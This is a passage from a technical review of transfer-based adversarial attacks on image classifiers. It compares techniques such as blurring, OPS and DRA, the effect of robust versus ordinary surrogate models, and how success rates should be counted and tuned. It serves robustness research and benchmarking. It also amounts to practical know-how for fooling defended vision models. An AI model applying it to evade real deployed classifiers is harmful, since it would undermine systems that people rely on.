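| Visformer | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| Swin | 84.7% | 68.4% |
| Adversarially trained model | 44.8% | 49.4% |
| HGD | 84.7% | 74.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| NRP | 76.3% | 72.1% |
| DiffPure | 32.4% | 46.5% |

BSR does better on every normally trained model and on HGD and NRP, while MFI does better on the adversarially trained model, randomised smoothing and DiffPure. The reversal in the means therefore depends on which defences the benchmark includes. With more denoisers like HGD, BSR would have been ahead in both groups.

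MFI ranks below BSR on normally trained models because BSR, a separate technique, gained more there. MFI still more than doubles MI-FGSM's mean on these models, so its lower rank isn't evidence that it gave up success on them to do well against defences.

Reversals are also uncommon. Ranking the nineteen input transformations by mean success on normally trained models, and again by mean success on defences, gives a rank correlation of about 0.91, where 1 would mean identical orders. The largest disagreements involve MFI, which is tenth on normally trained models and fifth on defences, and the translation-invariant attack, which is last on normally trained models and fifteenth on defences. An attack's success on normally trained models therefore predicts its rank against this set of defences well, but predicts its success rate there poorly.

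The correlation is weaker in some other comparisons. Zhang and colleagues tested two attacks that search for flat regions. RAP finds the nearby point with the lowest loss and computes the gradient there, while NCS samples several nearby points and avoids repeating recent ones. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, both averaged about 79% success on six other normally trained convolutional networks. On four adversarially trained models, RAP averaged 19% and NCS 49%.

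However, RAP ran for 400 steps and NCS apparently for ten, so part of the gap could come from RAP fitting its perturbations more closely to normally trained models. In the 2026 benchmark, RAP was again much stronger on normally trained models than on defences, with mean success rates of 58.4% and 37.6%. The blurred attack had almost the same mean against defences, but its mean on normally trained models was only 31.1%.

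The surrogate's training may partly explain such gaps. Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better between models with the same training strategy, which they attribute to a shared focus on certain frequencies. A normally trained surrogate would then tend to produce perturbations that work better against other normally trained models. A technique that changes the perturbation's frequencies, as the blur does, could make it less effective against those models and more effective against defended ones. This fits the blur's results, but it can't be the whole explanation, because DIM and OPS use the same surrogate and improve success against both groups.

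### Three claims about the cost

Write $N(a)$ for attack $a$'s mean success rate on normally trained targets and $D(a)$ for its mean on defended ones. The statement that gains against defences cost success elsewhere could mean any of the following:

- Turning up a setting within one attack, such as its kernel size, raises $D$ and lowers $N$.
- Adding a particular technique to a baseline attack raises $D$ and lowers $N$.
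- No attack can have both a high $D$ and a high $N$, however it works.

The claim about adding a technique has support only for the blur. The benchmark's comparison with MI-FGSM shows a gain against defended models and a loss against normally trained ones in the same experiment. Liu and Wang's results suggest that the loss varies with the surrogate and grows when the baseline attack is stronger. For the other eighteen input transformations, the benchmark's means show no loss.

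The clearest evidence on changing a setting within one attack is still Gao and colleagues' test of the patch-wise kernel, in which the most effective kernel was larger against defended models than against normally trained ones. Testing blur kernels from 3×3 to 21×21 against both groups, using one surrogate, would show whether the same is true of the blur and at what size success against normally trained models begins to fall.

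In recent ablations, which change one part of an attack at a time, success against defended and normally trained models mostly rises or falls together. Zhang and colleagues started with a version of MI-FGSM that averages gradients from 20 random nearby points, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. They added their two flatness measures, then a rule for choosing more varied points. Mean success rose from 61% to 72% and then 73% on four normally trained models, and from 53% to 60% and then 61% on two models defended with ensemble adversarial training. The same additions also raised success on all six models when the surrogate was Inception-ResNet v2.

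They also compared three ways of estimating how the gradient changes around a point. A forward difference compares the gradient at the point with one a small step ahead, a backward difference uses a step behind, and a central difference uses both sides. With Inception v3 as the surrogate, the forward difference had the highest success rate and the backward difference the lowest on all twelve targets, six normally trained and six defended. On ResMLP, a normally trained network without convolutions or attention, success was 61.9% with the backward difference, 67.5% with the central and 72.3% with the forward. On a defended Inception v3, the corresponding rates were 63.5%, 68.9% and 73.0%. The choice of method changes the attack's strength a good deal without favouring either group.

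One of Zhang and colleagues' settings may affect success against defended and normally trained models differently. It controls how far the sampling rule moves each point away from the areas it has just sampled. They used 0.0094 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, or about 2.4 out of 255, and write that success against adversarially trained models might decrease above this value. If so, raising the setting reduces success against defended models first, the reverse of the usual worry. This is only weak evidence of a trade-off, because the wording is tentative and the discussion gives no success rates.

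Liu and Wang varied the maximum shift in LI-Boost and found that success against nine normally trained models, including the surrogate, peaked at six pixels and then declined. They suggest that larger shifts make it too difficult to find one perturbation that works in every position. A maximum shift chosen for defended models might exceed six pixels and so reduce success against normally trained ones, but they didn't test different shifts against defended models.

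OPS leads on nearly everything, so the results don't support the claim that no attack can do well against both defended and normally trained models. If there were such a limit, then among the strongest attacks, those with a higher $D$ should have a lower $N$. Among the benchmark's untargeted attacks built on one surrogate, only DRA beats OPS on either mean, with 82.3% against defences compared with 82.0% for OPS, and DRA still averages 88.2% on normally trained models.

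A limit could still appear at a smaller budget. At 16/255, OPS already reaches 96.5% success on normally trained models, which leaves little room for a different version to do better.

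## What changes when the surrogate is adversarially trained or the defence is stronger?

An attacker can also tune for defended targets by keeping the same attack and running it on a defended surrogate. At a perturbation budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, this usually raises success against adversarially trained targets by a few percentage points and lowers it against normally trained ones by tens of points. At 16/255, attacks built on lightly adversarially trained surrogates have done better against both groups, but nobody has yet separated the effect of the budget from that of the training.

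### The same attacks on two surrogates

Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested 13 attacks under the rules of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong attacks with full access to the model. The tests used 5,000 ImageNet photographs and a budget of 4/255, and any changed prediction counted as a success. Nine of the attacks are transfer attacks. The other four query the target, and two of them, BASES and TREMBA, also use surrogates.

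To see how the surrogate affects the results, Djilani and colleagues ran most of the attacks with two versions of WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate, one normally trained and one a robust version from the leaderboard. BASES and TREMBA need several surrogates, so for these they used groups of normally trained or robust models. One target was undefended and four were robust, including an ensemble that combines a robust model with a normally trained one. The means below cover all eleven attacks that use surrogates.

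| Target | MI-FGSM, ordinary surrogate | MI-FGSM, robust surrogate | Mean, ordinary surrogates | Mean, robust surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 51.6% | 16.0% | 60.1% | 24.9% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-18 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 1.8% | 10.7% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 0.6% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Robust Swin-L | 0.5% | 8.9% | 0.8% | 7.0% |
| Ensemble of a robust and an ordinary model | 2.0% | 7.6% | 2.5% | 6.4% |

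Robust surrogates lowered the mean success rate on the undefended ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points, and all eleven attacks did worse. Against the robust targets, they raised the mean by about 6.5 points (the paper reports both 6.49 and 6.42). On these averages, an attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended should choose a robust surrogate only if the target is more than about 84% likely to be robust.

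The gain is more impressive than it looks, because a change of 4/255 can fool these models on only a minority of images. AutoAttack, with full access to Swin-L, fooled it on 26%. MI-FGSM, with no access to Swin-L, fooled it on about a third as many images when run on the robust surrogate and on almost none when run on the ordinary one.

The change of surrogate made the least difference to the ensemble. The ensemble ranked second on the leaderboard against AutoAttack, yet MI-FGSM from an ordinary surrogate fooled it more often than the attack fooled much lower-ranked models from 2020. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the cause is its normally trained half, which would make the ensemble partly similar to either kind of surrogate.

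They also measured the angle between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 images. Robust targets aligned better with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the architectures were very different. Demontis and colleagues had linked gradient alignment to transfer on much smaller models, and this result suggests that the same explanation applies to ImageNet networks.

### Why LGV looks like an exception

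LGV continues training the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves copies along the way and attacks those copies. With an ordinary surrogate, it fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 87.39% of images and the adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 2.17%. The two targets also differ in architecture, but the defence probably accounts for nearly all of the drop. In another experiment by Djilani and colleagues, where both targets were ResNet-50s, LGV fooled the undefended one on 90.1% of images and the adversarially trained one on 1.3%.

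When LGV started from the robust surrogate, it still fooled the undefended ResNet-50 on 81.3% of images, but the adversarially trained ResNet-18 on only 2.8%. LGV's extra training had removed the surrogate's robustness. When Djilani and colleagues ran AutoAttack on ten of LGV's copies, none classified a single attacked image correctly. Ten copies made by the Ghost attack, which randomly perturbs the network's skip connections without retraining it, kept an average accuracy of 51.5% under AutoAttack.

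LGV was therefore attacking models that had lost their robustness, and its perturbations behaved like those from ordinary models. This is good evidence that the surrogate's robustness itself changes which targets an attack can fool, since the architecture and starting weights stayed the same.

The Ghost result is also relevant to white-box success. If a robust surrogate still classifies half the images correctly under AutoAttack, an attacker who uses it will fool the surrogate itself much less often than they would a normally trained one. This drop comes from choosing a model that is harder to fool, and it doesn't mean that the attack has become weaker.

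### The choice of surrogate as a game

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran a larger comparison, with nine attacks and 181 models. They ranked the defended models by accuracy under AutoAttack, used the least robust, median and most robust as surrogates, and compared these with undefended surrogates. The perturbation budget was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table shows how far the attacks raised the targets' error rates above their rates on clean images, in percentage points averaged over the nine attacks.

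| Targets | Undefended surrogates | Least robust defended surrogate | Median | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 14.7 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 5.4 | 8.2 | 7.8 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 4.4 |

As in *RobustBlack*, a defended surrogate helps against defended targets and does much worse against undefended ones. This result covers 68 undefended and 17 defended ImageNet targets, whereas *RobustBlack* covers five models in all. LGV was again the exception. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it added 89.5 points of error to undefended targets, almost as much as with undefended surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues also suspect that LGV's extra training removes the surrogate's robustness.

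They then treated the choice of surrogate as a game. The attacker chooses an undefended or a defended surrogate, the defender chooses an undefended or a defended target, and the attacker's payoff is the target's total error rate. For VNI-FGSM, an attack that combines variance tuning with a look-ahead form of momentum, the ImageNet payoffs are:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
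|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.2% | 30.0% |
| Defended | 34.8% | 36.4% |

The attacker does best by matching the defender's choice. If neither side knows the other's choice, the best strategies are mixed, with the attacker using a defended surrogate about 95% of the time and the defender deploying a defended model about 78% of the time. If the defender reveals its choice, the attacker can match it and gain 0.34 percentage points. Revealing the choice helped the attacker in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, but never by more than about one point.

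In this example, a defender might deploy an undefended model because it is more accurate on clean images. The payoff counts every error, and the defended ImageNet models' error rate was about four percentage points higher before any attack. If the payoff counted only the errors that VNI-FGSM added, a defended target would be the better choice against either surrogate, and the defender would lose nothing by revealing that choice.

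In the study, tests with only undefended surrogates understated how much damage transfer attacks can do to defended models. Letting the attacker choose the surrogate as well as the attack multiplied the error added to defended targets by 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, OPS, the best attack from undefended surrogates, added 4.6 points of error to defended targets, while VNI-FGSM added 17.2 points from the median defended surrogate. The multiples are large partly because attacks from undefended surrogates added little error to begin with. They don't apply to undefended targets, where the usual undefended surrogates were already the better choice.

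The ranking of attacks also changed. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, OPS led in almost every test at 16/255 from an undefended surrogate. In these ImageNet tests at 4/255, Admix beat OPS on undefended targets, and VNI-FGSM, PGN and Admix beat it on defended targets when the attacks used the median defended surrogate. The undefended surrogates could differ between attacks, so the comparison with Admix on undefended targets isn't exact. Still, replacing the surrogate improved VNI-FGSM against defended models more than switching to OPS would have.

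### Surrogates that help against both groups

*Defense That Attacks* reports a different result for undefended targets. The study adversarially trained 36 architectures and used four of the smaller ones as surrogates, each in a normally trained and an adversarially trained version. The targets were eight larger architectures, also in both versions. The attack was MIG, which adds momentum to integrated gradients, run on 2,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 16/255.

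The results are accuracies, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Targets | Clean images | Attack from normally trained surrogates | Attack from adversarially trained surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 78.3% | 32.9% | 26.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.1% | 13.2% |

Adversarially trained surrogates did better against both adversarially and normally trained targets. As in the other studies, the improvement was larger against adversarially trained targets. Against normally trained targets it was about six points, whereas *RobustBlack* found a loss of 35 points.

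The adversarially trained surrogate did better than the ordinary one in 27 of the 32 pairs of surrogate architecture and normally trained target. In three of the five exceptions, the surrogate and target were close relatives (DenseNet-121 against DenseNet-201, EfficientNet-B0 against EfficientNet-B7, and ViT-Tiny against ViT-Base). A fourth was EfficientNet-B0 against MobileNetV3, whose design borrows from EfficientNet. So the ordinary surrogate kept its advantage where the two models probably had the most in common, as the gradient alignment account predicts.

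The two versions of each surrogate also differ in more than adversarial training. The normally trained models used ready-made weights from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, while the researchers trained the adversarial versions themselves. Differences in data augmentation or training length could explain part of a six-point gain, but they could hardly explain the 35-point gain on adversarially trained targets.

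### Light training or a large budget?

One likely explanation for the conflict over undefended targets is the strength of the adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* trained its models on perturbations of only 2/255. At 4/255, PGD cut the accuracy of the four adversarially trained surrogates to between 7% and 14%. The surrogate in *RobustBlack* was much more robust, judging by its Ghost copies, which kept about half their accuracy under the stronger AutoAttack. A surrogate with light adversarial training may lose some of the quirks that make a perturbation specific to one model and still share many weaknesses with normally trained models.

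Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon argued for using slightly robust surrogates in targeted transfer attacks in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021). According to Djilani and colleagues, the paper's robust surrogate was a ResNet-50 with plain adversarial training, which counts as only slightly robust today. They also cite *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2024), which studied training on mildly perturbed images and linked its effect on transfer to smoother models and more similar gradients. They consider this work compatible with their own because it tested mildly robust surrogates, while they tested very robust ones.

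But the results of Fenaux and colleagues don't fit this explanation well. If less adversarial training made a surrogate better against undefended targets, their least robust defended surrogate should have beaten the other two, but it did worse than both on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is only mild evidence against the explanation, because the three surrogates also differed in other ways, and even the least robust may have had stronger adversarial training than those in *Defense That Attacks*.

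Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether a surrogate's robustness affects transfer to defended targets. They took one CIFAR-10 model from each tenth of the robustness ranking and used each as a surrogate to attack all the other defended models. The correlation between surrogate robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across attacks. They conclude that a surrogate's robustness matters little once it is defended. With only ten surrogates, though, a correlation of 0.5 could easily be due to chance, but it could also reflect a real and fairly strong relationship.

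The other explanation is the perturbation budget. On ImageNet, both studies that found a large loss of attack success on undefended targets used 4/255, while *Defense That Attacks* used 16/255. A robust surrogate changes its prediction only when the image changes a good deal, so a perturbation built on it has to disturb features that resist small changes. A budget of 4/255 may be too small for this, and the perturbation also lacks the fine patterns that would have fooled a normally trained model. The larger budget may allow the attack to damage features that every model uses.

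The perturbation budget probably explains more of the conflict than the strength of the training, but the evidence doesn't settle it. *RobustBlack* tests attacks at 16/255, but only from ordinary surrogates. Separating the two explanations would require training one architecture against several perturbation sizes and attacking from every version at both 4/255 and 16/255.

### DRA

DRA shows that a surrogate altered without adversarial training can work well against both groups. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method fine-tunes the surrogate with the usual classification loss and a penalty on its gradients. These gradients give the direction in which an image becomes more typical of its class according to the model, and the penalty is small when that direction matches the one found in the training data. An attacker who follows the reverse of such a gradient moves the image away from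 its class in general, not just according to one model.

In the benchmark, at 16/255, DRA fooled every unseen normally trained model on at least 75.3% of images and every defence on at least 70.8%. The lowest rates for MI-FGSM were 14.5% and 13.3%. Compared with OPS, DRA's advantage was on two defences:

| Target | OPS | DRA |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained model | 60.9% | 70.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 69.4% | 85.7% |
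| HGD | 98.1% | 93.2% |
| NRP | 92.5% | 86.4% |
| DiffPure | 88.9% | 75.3% |

Without the errors that the adversarially trained model probably makes on clean images, DRA added roughly 31 points of error there and OPS 21.

A possible reason is that fine-tuning changes the surrogate's gradients in a way that adversarial training also does. Dong and colleagues cited evidence that the gradients of defended models follow what people see in an image, and a gradient that follows the data might do the same. If so, DRA's surrogate has the benefit of a robust model but stays similar enough to normally trained models for its attacks to fool them too. The benchmark doesn't compare gradients, so this is a guess.

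DRA succeeded in tests at 16/255, as did the surrogates in *Defense That Attacks*. Zheng and colleagues found that DRA needs a larger budget than most attacks to stay strong. An attacker limited to 4/255 therefore can't rely on DRA to avoid the choice that *RobustBlack* describes.

### What the older defences can still tell us

The 2019 result for the translation-invariant attack came from defences that did little to make the models themselves hard to fool. Djilani and colleagues tested the same kind of blur, with a 15×15 kernel, on models that resist strong white-box attacks. Their "TI-FGSM" includes momentum and input diversity, so it corresponds to TI-DIM, and comparing it with DIM isolates the blur. These are the rates at 16/255 from a single ordinary surrogate, WideResNet-50-2:

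| Target | DIM | TI-DIM |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-50 | 94.6% | 83.5% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 (2020) | 13.1% | 18.0% |
| Robust ConvNeXt-L | 5.2% | 7.4% |
| Robust Swin-L | 4.5% | 6.8% |

The later results agree with the direction of the 2019 finding. The blur improved DIM on eight of the nine robust models, and TI-DIM was the strongest of ten transfer attacks on the same eight. The ninth was an ensemble, half of which was normally trained.

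The effect is much smaller against strongly adversarially trained models. Using four surrogates, as Dong and colleagues did for their 82% average, would probably raise the newer figures somewhat, but nowhere near 82%. BASES combines ten ordinary surrogates and also queries the target, yet at 16/255 it fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on only 13.8% of images and Swin-L on 4.8%. A high success rate against the defences of 2017 to 2019 is therefore weak evidence of how an attack will do against a strongly adversarially trained model.

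The blur also gains less against these stronger defences, relative to what it loses on the undefended model. At 16/255, it lost 11 points on the undefended ResNet-50 and gained about five on the adversarially trained one. At 4/255, it lost 28 points on the undefended model, falling from 71.3% to 43.6%, and gained less than one on the adversarially trained model.

With the robust WideResNet-101-2 as the surrogate, the blur no longer helped. At 4/255 it lowered DIM's success on all five targets, including from 8.7% to 6.8% on Swin-L and from 15.3% to 8.5% on the undefended ResNet-50. A robust surrogate already removes much of the mismatch that the blur was meant to reduce, so the blur only makes the gradient less accurate.

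## How should success rates be counted, averaged and tuned?

A fair test of whether a transfer technique lowers success rates fixes the settings in advance and counts only images that the target classified correctly before the attack. It also reports results separately for the surrogate, normally trained targets and defended targets. Most of the studies compared so far skipped at least one of these steps, which can make a trade-off appear or disappear.

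### What counts as a success

Suppose a defended model misclassifies 380 of 1,000 clean photographs. After an attack it still gets those 380 wrong, though it gives 70 of them a different wrong label, and it gets another 30 wrong as well. The success rate of this invented attack depends on the definition:

| What counts as a success | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | 410 of 1,000 | 41.0% |
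| Any changed prediction | 100 of 1,000 | 10.0% |
| A wrong answer on an image the model first got right | 30 of 620 | 4.8% |

Wang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a success, including errors the model makes without an attack. An attack that changed nothing would score 38% in this example. The same problem arises with real defences. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues measured clean accuracies from 49.0% to 77.3% for seven ImageNet defences. An attack that changed nothing would therefore score 51% against the least accurate defence, compared with 22% against the undefended Inception v3 in the same study.

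Counting errors that a model already makes on clean images can reverse a comparison between defended and normally trained targets. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, transferred DIM images reduced accuracy to 73.3% on an undefended ResNet-56 and 55.3% on Convex, a model trained so that some of its answers are provably safe from small changes. If every wrong answer counts, the defended model looks much easier to fool (44.7% against 26.7%). But accuracy on clean images was only 66.3% for Convex, compared with 92.6% for ResNet-56. Assuming the attack corrected no existing errors, it flipped about 17% of Convex's correct answers and 21% of ResNet-56's, so by this measure the defended model is harder to fool.

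Dong, Fu and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving out images that the model gets wrong without an attack:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{adv})\ne y_i\}}{\#\{i: f(x_i)=y_i\}}.$$

Djilani and colleagues count changed predictions for a similar reason, to keep a model's clean accuracy from determining how robust it looks. With this count, an attack that does nothing scores zero, as it should. However, the count also includes changes from one wrong label to another, and even from a wrong label to the right one. A model is probably unsure about many of the images it gets wrong, so their labels may change easily. In the invented example, these images account for 70 of the 100 successes.

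Leaving out misclassified images also has a drawback, because each target is then tested on a different set of images, and an inaccurate target may be tested only on easy ones. Li and colleagues avoided this by selecting 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten of their models classified correctly. They reported the targets' accuracy on the attacked images instead of a success rate, because a model added later might misclassify some of the clean images. Such photographs are probably easier than average, so attacks may look weaker on them. Adding an inaccurate defended model to the selection would make the remaining images easier still.

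### Counting only images that fooled the surrogate

Another definition is the share of images fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2020) reports this as the untargeted transfer rate, alongside an ordinary error rate on images that both models first classified correctly. The transfer rate helps separate attacks that fail even on the surrogate from those that fool the surrogate but not the target.

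The transfer rate alone is a poor way to look for a trade-off, because it excludes every image on which the white-box attack failed. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, DeCoWA fooled its surrogate, ResNet-50, on 926 of 1,000 images and VGG-16 on 987. At least 913 images must have fooled both models, so the transfer rate to VGG-16, which leaves out the 74 white-box failures, is between 98.6% and 100%.

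The measure could overstate a weak attack's strength even more. FGSM fooled the surrogate on only 492 images, and those were probably the easiest to attack, so a large share of them may have fooled VGG-16 too. An attack that fooled both models on the same 100 easy images and failed on the other 900 would have a perfect transfer rate. The rate is therefore useful only alongside the white-box success rate.

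The success rate of a targeted attack also depends on whether any error counts or only the chosen label. Inkawhich and colleagues built attacks that push an image's internal features towards those of the chosen class. One version also pushes the features away from the original class, while the other also makes them as different as possible from the original image's features. When transferred from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50, the first version caused errors on 91.9% of images and produced the chosen label on 23.4%. The second caused fewer errors (81.7%) but produced the chosen label more often (30.9%).

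### The clean-error floor in the 2026 benchmark

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both have success rates of about 40% against the benchmark's adversarially trained model, but most of that probably comes from images the model misclassifies even without an attack. A short formula shows how much the attacks themselves may add.

Let $A$ be the share of all images that the model gets wrong after the attack and $e$ its error rate on clean images. Let $s$ be the share of correct answers that the attack flips, and $r$ the share of existing errors that it happens to correct. Then

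$$A=(1-e)\,s+e\,(1-r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{A-e\,(1-r)}{1-e}.$$

An untargeted attack pushes the model away from the correct label, so $r$ should usually be small. With $r=0$, $e=0.38$ and $A=0.41$, the formula gives $s=0.03/0.62$, or about 5%.

Wang and colleagues don't report the clean error rate of this model, but the column gives a clue. Its lowest entry is 38.4%, for ADA, an attack that trains a network to generate perturbations. If attacks seldom correct the model's errors, the clean error rate can't be much above 38%. It could be lower, since even ADA may have flipped some answers. The table shows the estimated share of correct answers flipped at two assumed clean error rates:

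| Attack | Reported rate | Flipped, if clean error is 38% | Flipped, if clean error is 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 4.2% | 8.6% |
| TI-MI-FGSM | 41.7% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 36.9% | 39.8% |

On either assumption, the first three attacks flipped roughly a tenth of the correct answers or fewer. The order of the attacks stays the same, because $s$ rises with $A$ when the target is fixed and $r$ is zero, but the relative gains change a lot. In relative terms, adding the blur to MI-FGSM raises the reported rate by less than 3% but raises the estimated share of flipped answers by 20% or 42%, depending on the assumption.

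These estimates are also sensitive to $r$. At a clean error rate of 38%, MI-FGSM would have flipped 7.3% of the correct answers, rather than 4.2%, if it also corrected one in twenty of the model's existing errors. Running the model once on the clean images would determine both $r$ and the clean error rate.

The randomised smoothing column also seems to have a floor, at about 26%. If the two floors are 38% and 26%, these models' clean errors contribute almost 13 points to I-FGSM's mean of 24.6% against the five defences, so more than half of that mean would have nothing to do with the attack. Besides inflating rates, a floor makes gains look smaller. On randomised smoothing, the blur raised the reported rate from 27.4% to 32.5%, but with a 26% floor, the share of correctly classified images that the attack flips rises from about 2% to about 9%.

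### Averages that hide opposite changes

The blur's half-point gain for MI-FGSM in the benchmark's overall mean combines a loss of 2.1 points on the surrogate, losses totalling 22.3 points on the normally trained targets and gains totalling 30.8 points on the defended ones:

$$\frac{-2.1-22.3+30.8}{13}\approx 0.5 .$$

Without DiffPure, the mean over the other twelve models would have fallen by about a point, so whether the blur helps on average depends on including that one defence.

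Including the surrogate in the average can also hide differences in transfer. FGSM's overall mean is only 2.6 points above I-FGSM's (30.3% against 27.7%), but its lead is 7.0 points on the twelve models other than the surrogate. I-FGSM's near-perfect white-box success offsets much of its poor transfer in the overall mean.

Each group should therefore have its own mean. For an attacker who can't tell whether a target will be normally trained or defended, the lower of those two groups' means is a useful summary. BSR has a higher overall average than MFI, 74.0% to 67.8%, but its lower group mean is 54.3%, compared with 57.5% for MFI. The comparison would be fairer with clean errors removed, since they raise the means for defended targets most.

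Testing whether a technique lowers success rates requires the largest drop from the baseline attack as well as the worst group's mean. The worst group is the defended one for MI-FGSM, at 31.5%, and the normally trained one once the blur is added, at 31.1%. These two means are nearly equal even though each group's own mean changed by several points. The largest drop is 3.2 points for a group and 9.1 points for a single target, Swin.

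The choice of surrogate deserves the same treatment. Li and colleagues ran each attack from ten surrogates and reported the average, best and worst results, which guards against favouring a technique that only suits one surrogate. But their figures still average over the targets, so they would have to be broken down by target group to show a trade-off like the one the blur causes.

### Tuning for each kind of target

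Let $\theta$ stand for a technique's settings, such as the size of its kernel, and $\theta_0$ for the setting that leaves the baseline attack unchanged. With $N$ and $D$ as before for the mean success rates against normally trained and defended targets, a researcher who picks the best setting separately for each group reports

$$\max_\theta N(\theta)\quad\text{and}\quad\max_\theta D(\theta).$$

If $\theta_0$ is one of the options, the first number can't be lower than $N(\theta_0)$. The researcher will find that the technique costs nothing on normally trained models, however badly it weakens the attack there. The benchmark's results for the blur show how this works:

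| Setting | Normally trained | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Blur off | 34.3% | 31.5% |
| Blur on | 31.1% | 37.7% |
| Best setting for each group | 34.3% | 37.7% |

No single attack achieved the gain of about six points that the last row seems to show without any tradeoff. Choosing between the two kernel sizes in the 2019 paper also assumes that the attacker knows what kind of model will receive the image, though this is a milder case because the smaller kernel still blurs the gradient.

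This assumption is sometimes reasonable, because the target's owner may have announced its defence or the attacker may be able to identify the model from a public leaderboard. Choosing the strongest setting for each target also makes sense when developers want to test how much damage an attack could do to their own model. The result then estimates the target's weakness, but it doesn't show that one attack works well everywhere.

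An attacker with only a rough idea of the target can still choose a single setting by estimating the probability $p$ that the target is defended. If the targets resemble those in the benchmark, the blur gains about 6.2 points on a defended target and loses about 3.2 on an undefended one. It therefore helps on average when $6.2p>3.2(1-p)$, or when $p$ is above roughly 34%.

Tuning an attack for each surrogate is always legitimate, because the attacker has access to the surrogate. Inkawhich and colleagues attacked the features of a chosen layer, and the best layer differed between their three surrogates. For a given surrogate, though, success varied with depth in much the same way on both targets, so an attacker could find the best layer by testing on one model and then use it against another.

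They chose the layers using ten image classes and then kept them for a test with all 1,000 classes. The mean targeted success rate fell from 34% to 30% with DenseNet-121 as the surrogate and rose from 18% to 20% with ResNet-50, so choosing the layer on a small sample did not inflate the results much. But all three models were normally trained convolutional networks, and the second test used the same models as the first. Settings may not carry over so easily between normally trained and defended models, since the best size for Gao and colleagues' patch-wise kernel differed between the two groups. The models used for tuning should include some from each group, and none of them should appear in the final test.

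Tuning and testing on the same images can also inflate the reported success rate. If ten settings all have a true success rate of 30% and a researcher tests each on a separate sample of 1,000 images, the highest measured rate will be about two percentage points too high. Testing all ten on the same images usually reduces this error but doesn't remove it.

### Equal budgets and equal computation

The gap between two attacks at one perturbation budget is a poor guide to the gap at another. In Inkawhich and colleagues' untargeted tests, their best feature attack caused errors on 37% of images at a budget of 4/255, nine percentage points more than the best baseline. At 8/255 it caused errors on 79%, and its lead grew to 27 points.

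Which model looks more robust can also depend on the perturbation budget. In the CIFAR-10 tests, transferred DIM images at 8/255 left the undefended ResNet-56 with slightly higher accuracy (73.3%) than a network trained against PGD (70.0%). But the median change needed to fool ResNet-56 was about 13.3/255, compared with 14.3/255 for the PGD-trained network. Somewhere between 8/255 and about 14/255, the undefended model became the easier target. Dong, Fu and colleagues therefore recommend plotting success against the budget instead of reporting it at a single budget. They also plot it against the number of steps or queries, since an attack that needs 100 steps to break a model is less efficient than one that needs ten.

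Djilani and colleagues make a related criticism of the evidence for ten theories of transferability. They say that the tests behind five of the theories, including gradient similarity, had no defended target, and that several used large budgets.

Equal steps don't guarantee equal computation. The number of gradients per image is roughly

$$\text{steps}\times\text{altered copies per step}\times\text{surrogates}.$$

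Ten steps of LI-Boost take as much computation as 300 steps of MI-FGSM. Li and colleagues note that many input transformations would benefit from averaging over several copies, which gives a technique tested with many copies an advantage over one tested with a single copy, so they allowed each transformation one copy per step. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the amount of computation, which at least lets readers see the difference.

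Their own example of an unfair comparison shows why computation matters. They note that some later gradient-based attacks do worse than the older VMI-FGSM, and suggest that researchers had overlooked strong baselines. AI-FGTM, for example, has an overall mean of 36.3%, compared with 52.7% for VMI-FGSM. But VMI-FGSM uses extra gradients from nearby points at each step, so part of its lead may come from the added computation. The comparison with MI-FGSM is stronger evidence against AI-FGTM, because MI-FGSM also needs just one gradient per step and still averages 38.3%.

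Wang and colleagues also advise comparing attacks within the same family and then testing whether techniques from different families work together. A technique's effect can depend heavily on which techniques the attack already uses. Li and colleagues' best combination included random noise, dropped patches, resizing, shifts and a form of momentum, and it reduced the targets' mean accuracy to 42.42%. Adding scaling, which usually helps, made the attack slightly weaker, with accuracy rising to 43.12%, and with Admix it rose to 44.11%. A technique that maintains the success of plain MI-FGSM could therefore still lower the success of a stronger attack.

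### Model weights, preprocessing and image files

Two models with the same name can have different weights, as the ResNet-50s in the benchmark and in Liu and Wang's tests probably did. A study should state which weights it used so that others can tell whether results differ because of the attack or the model.

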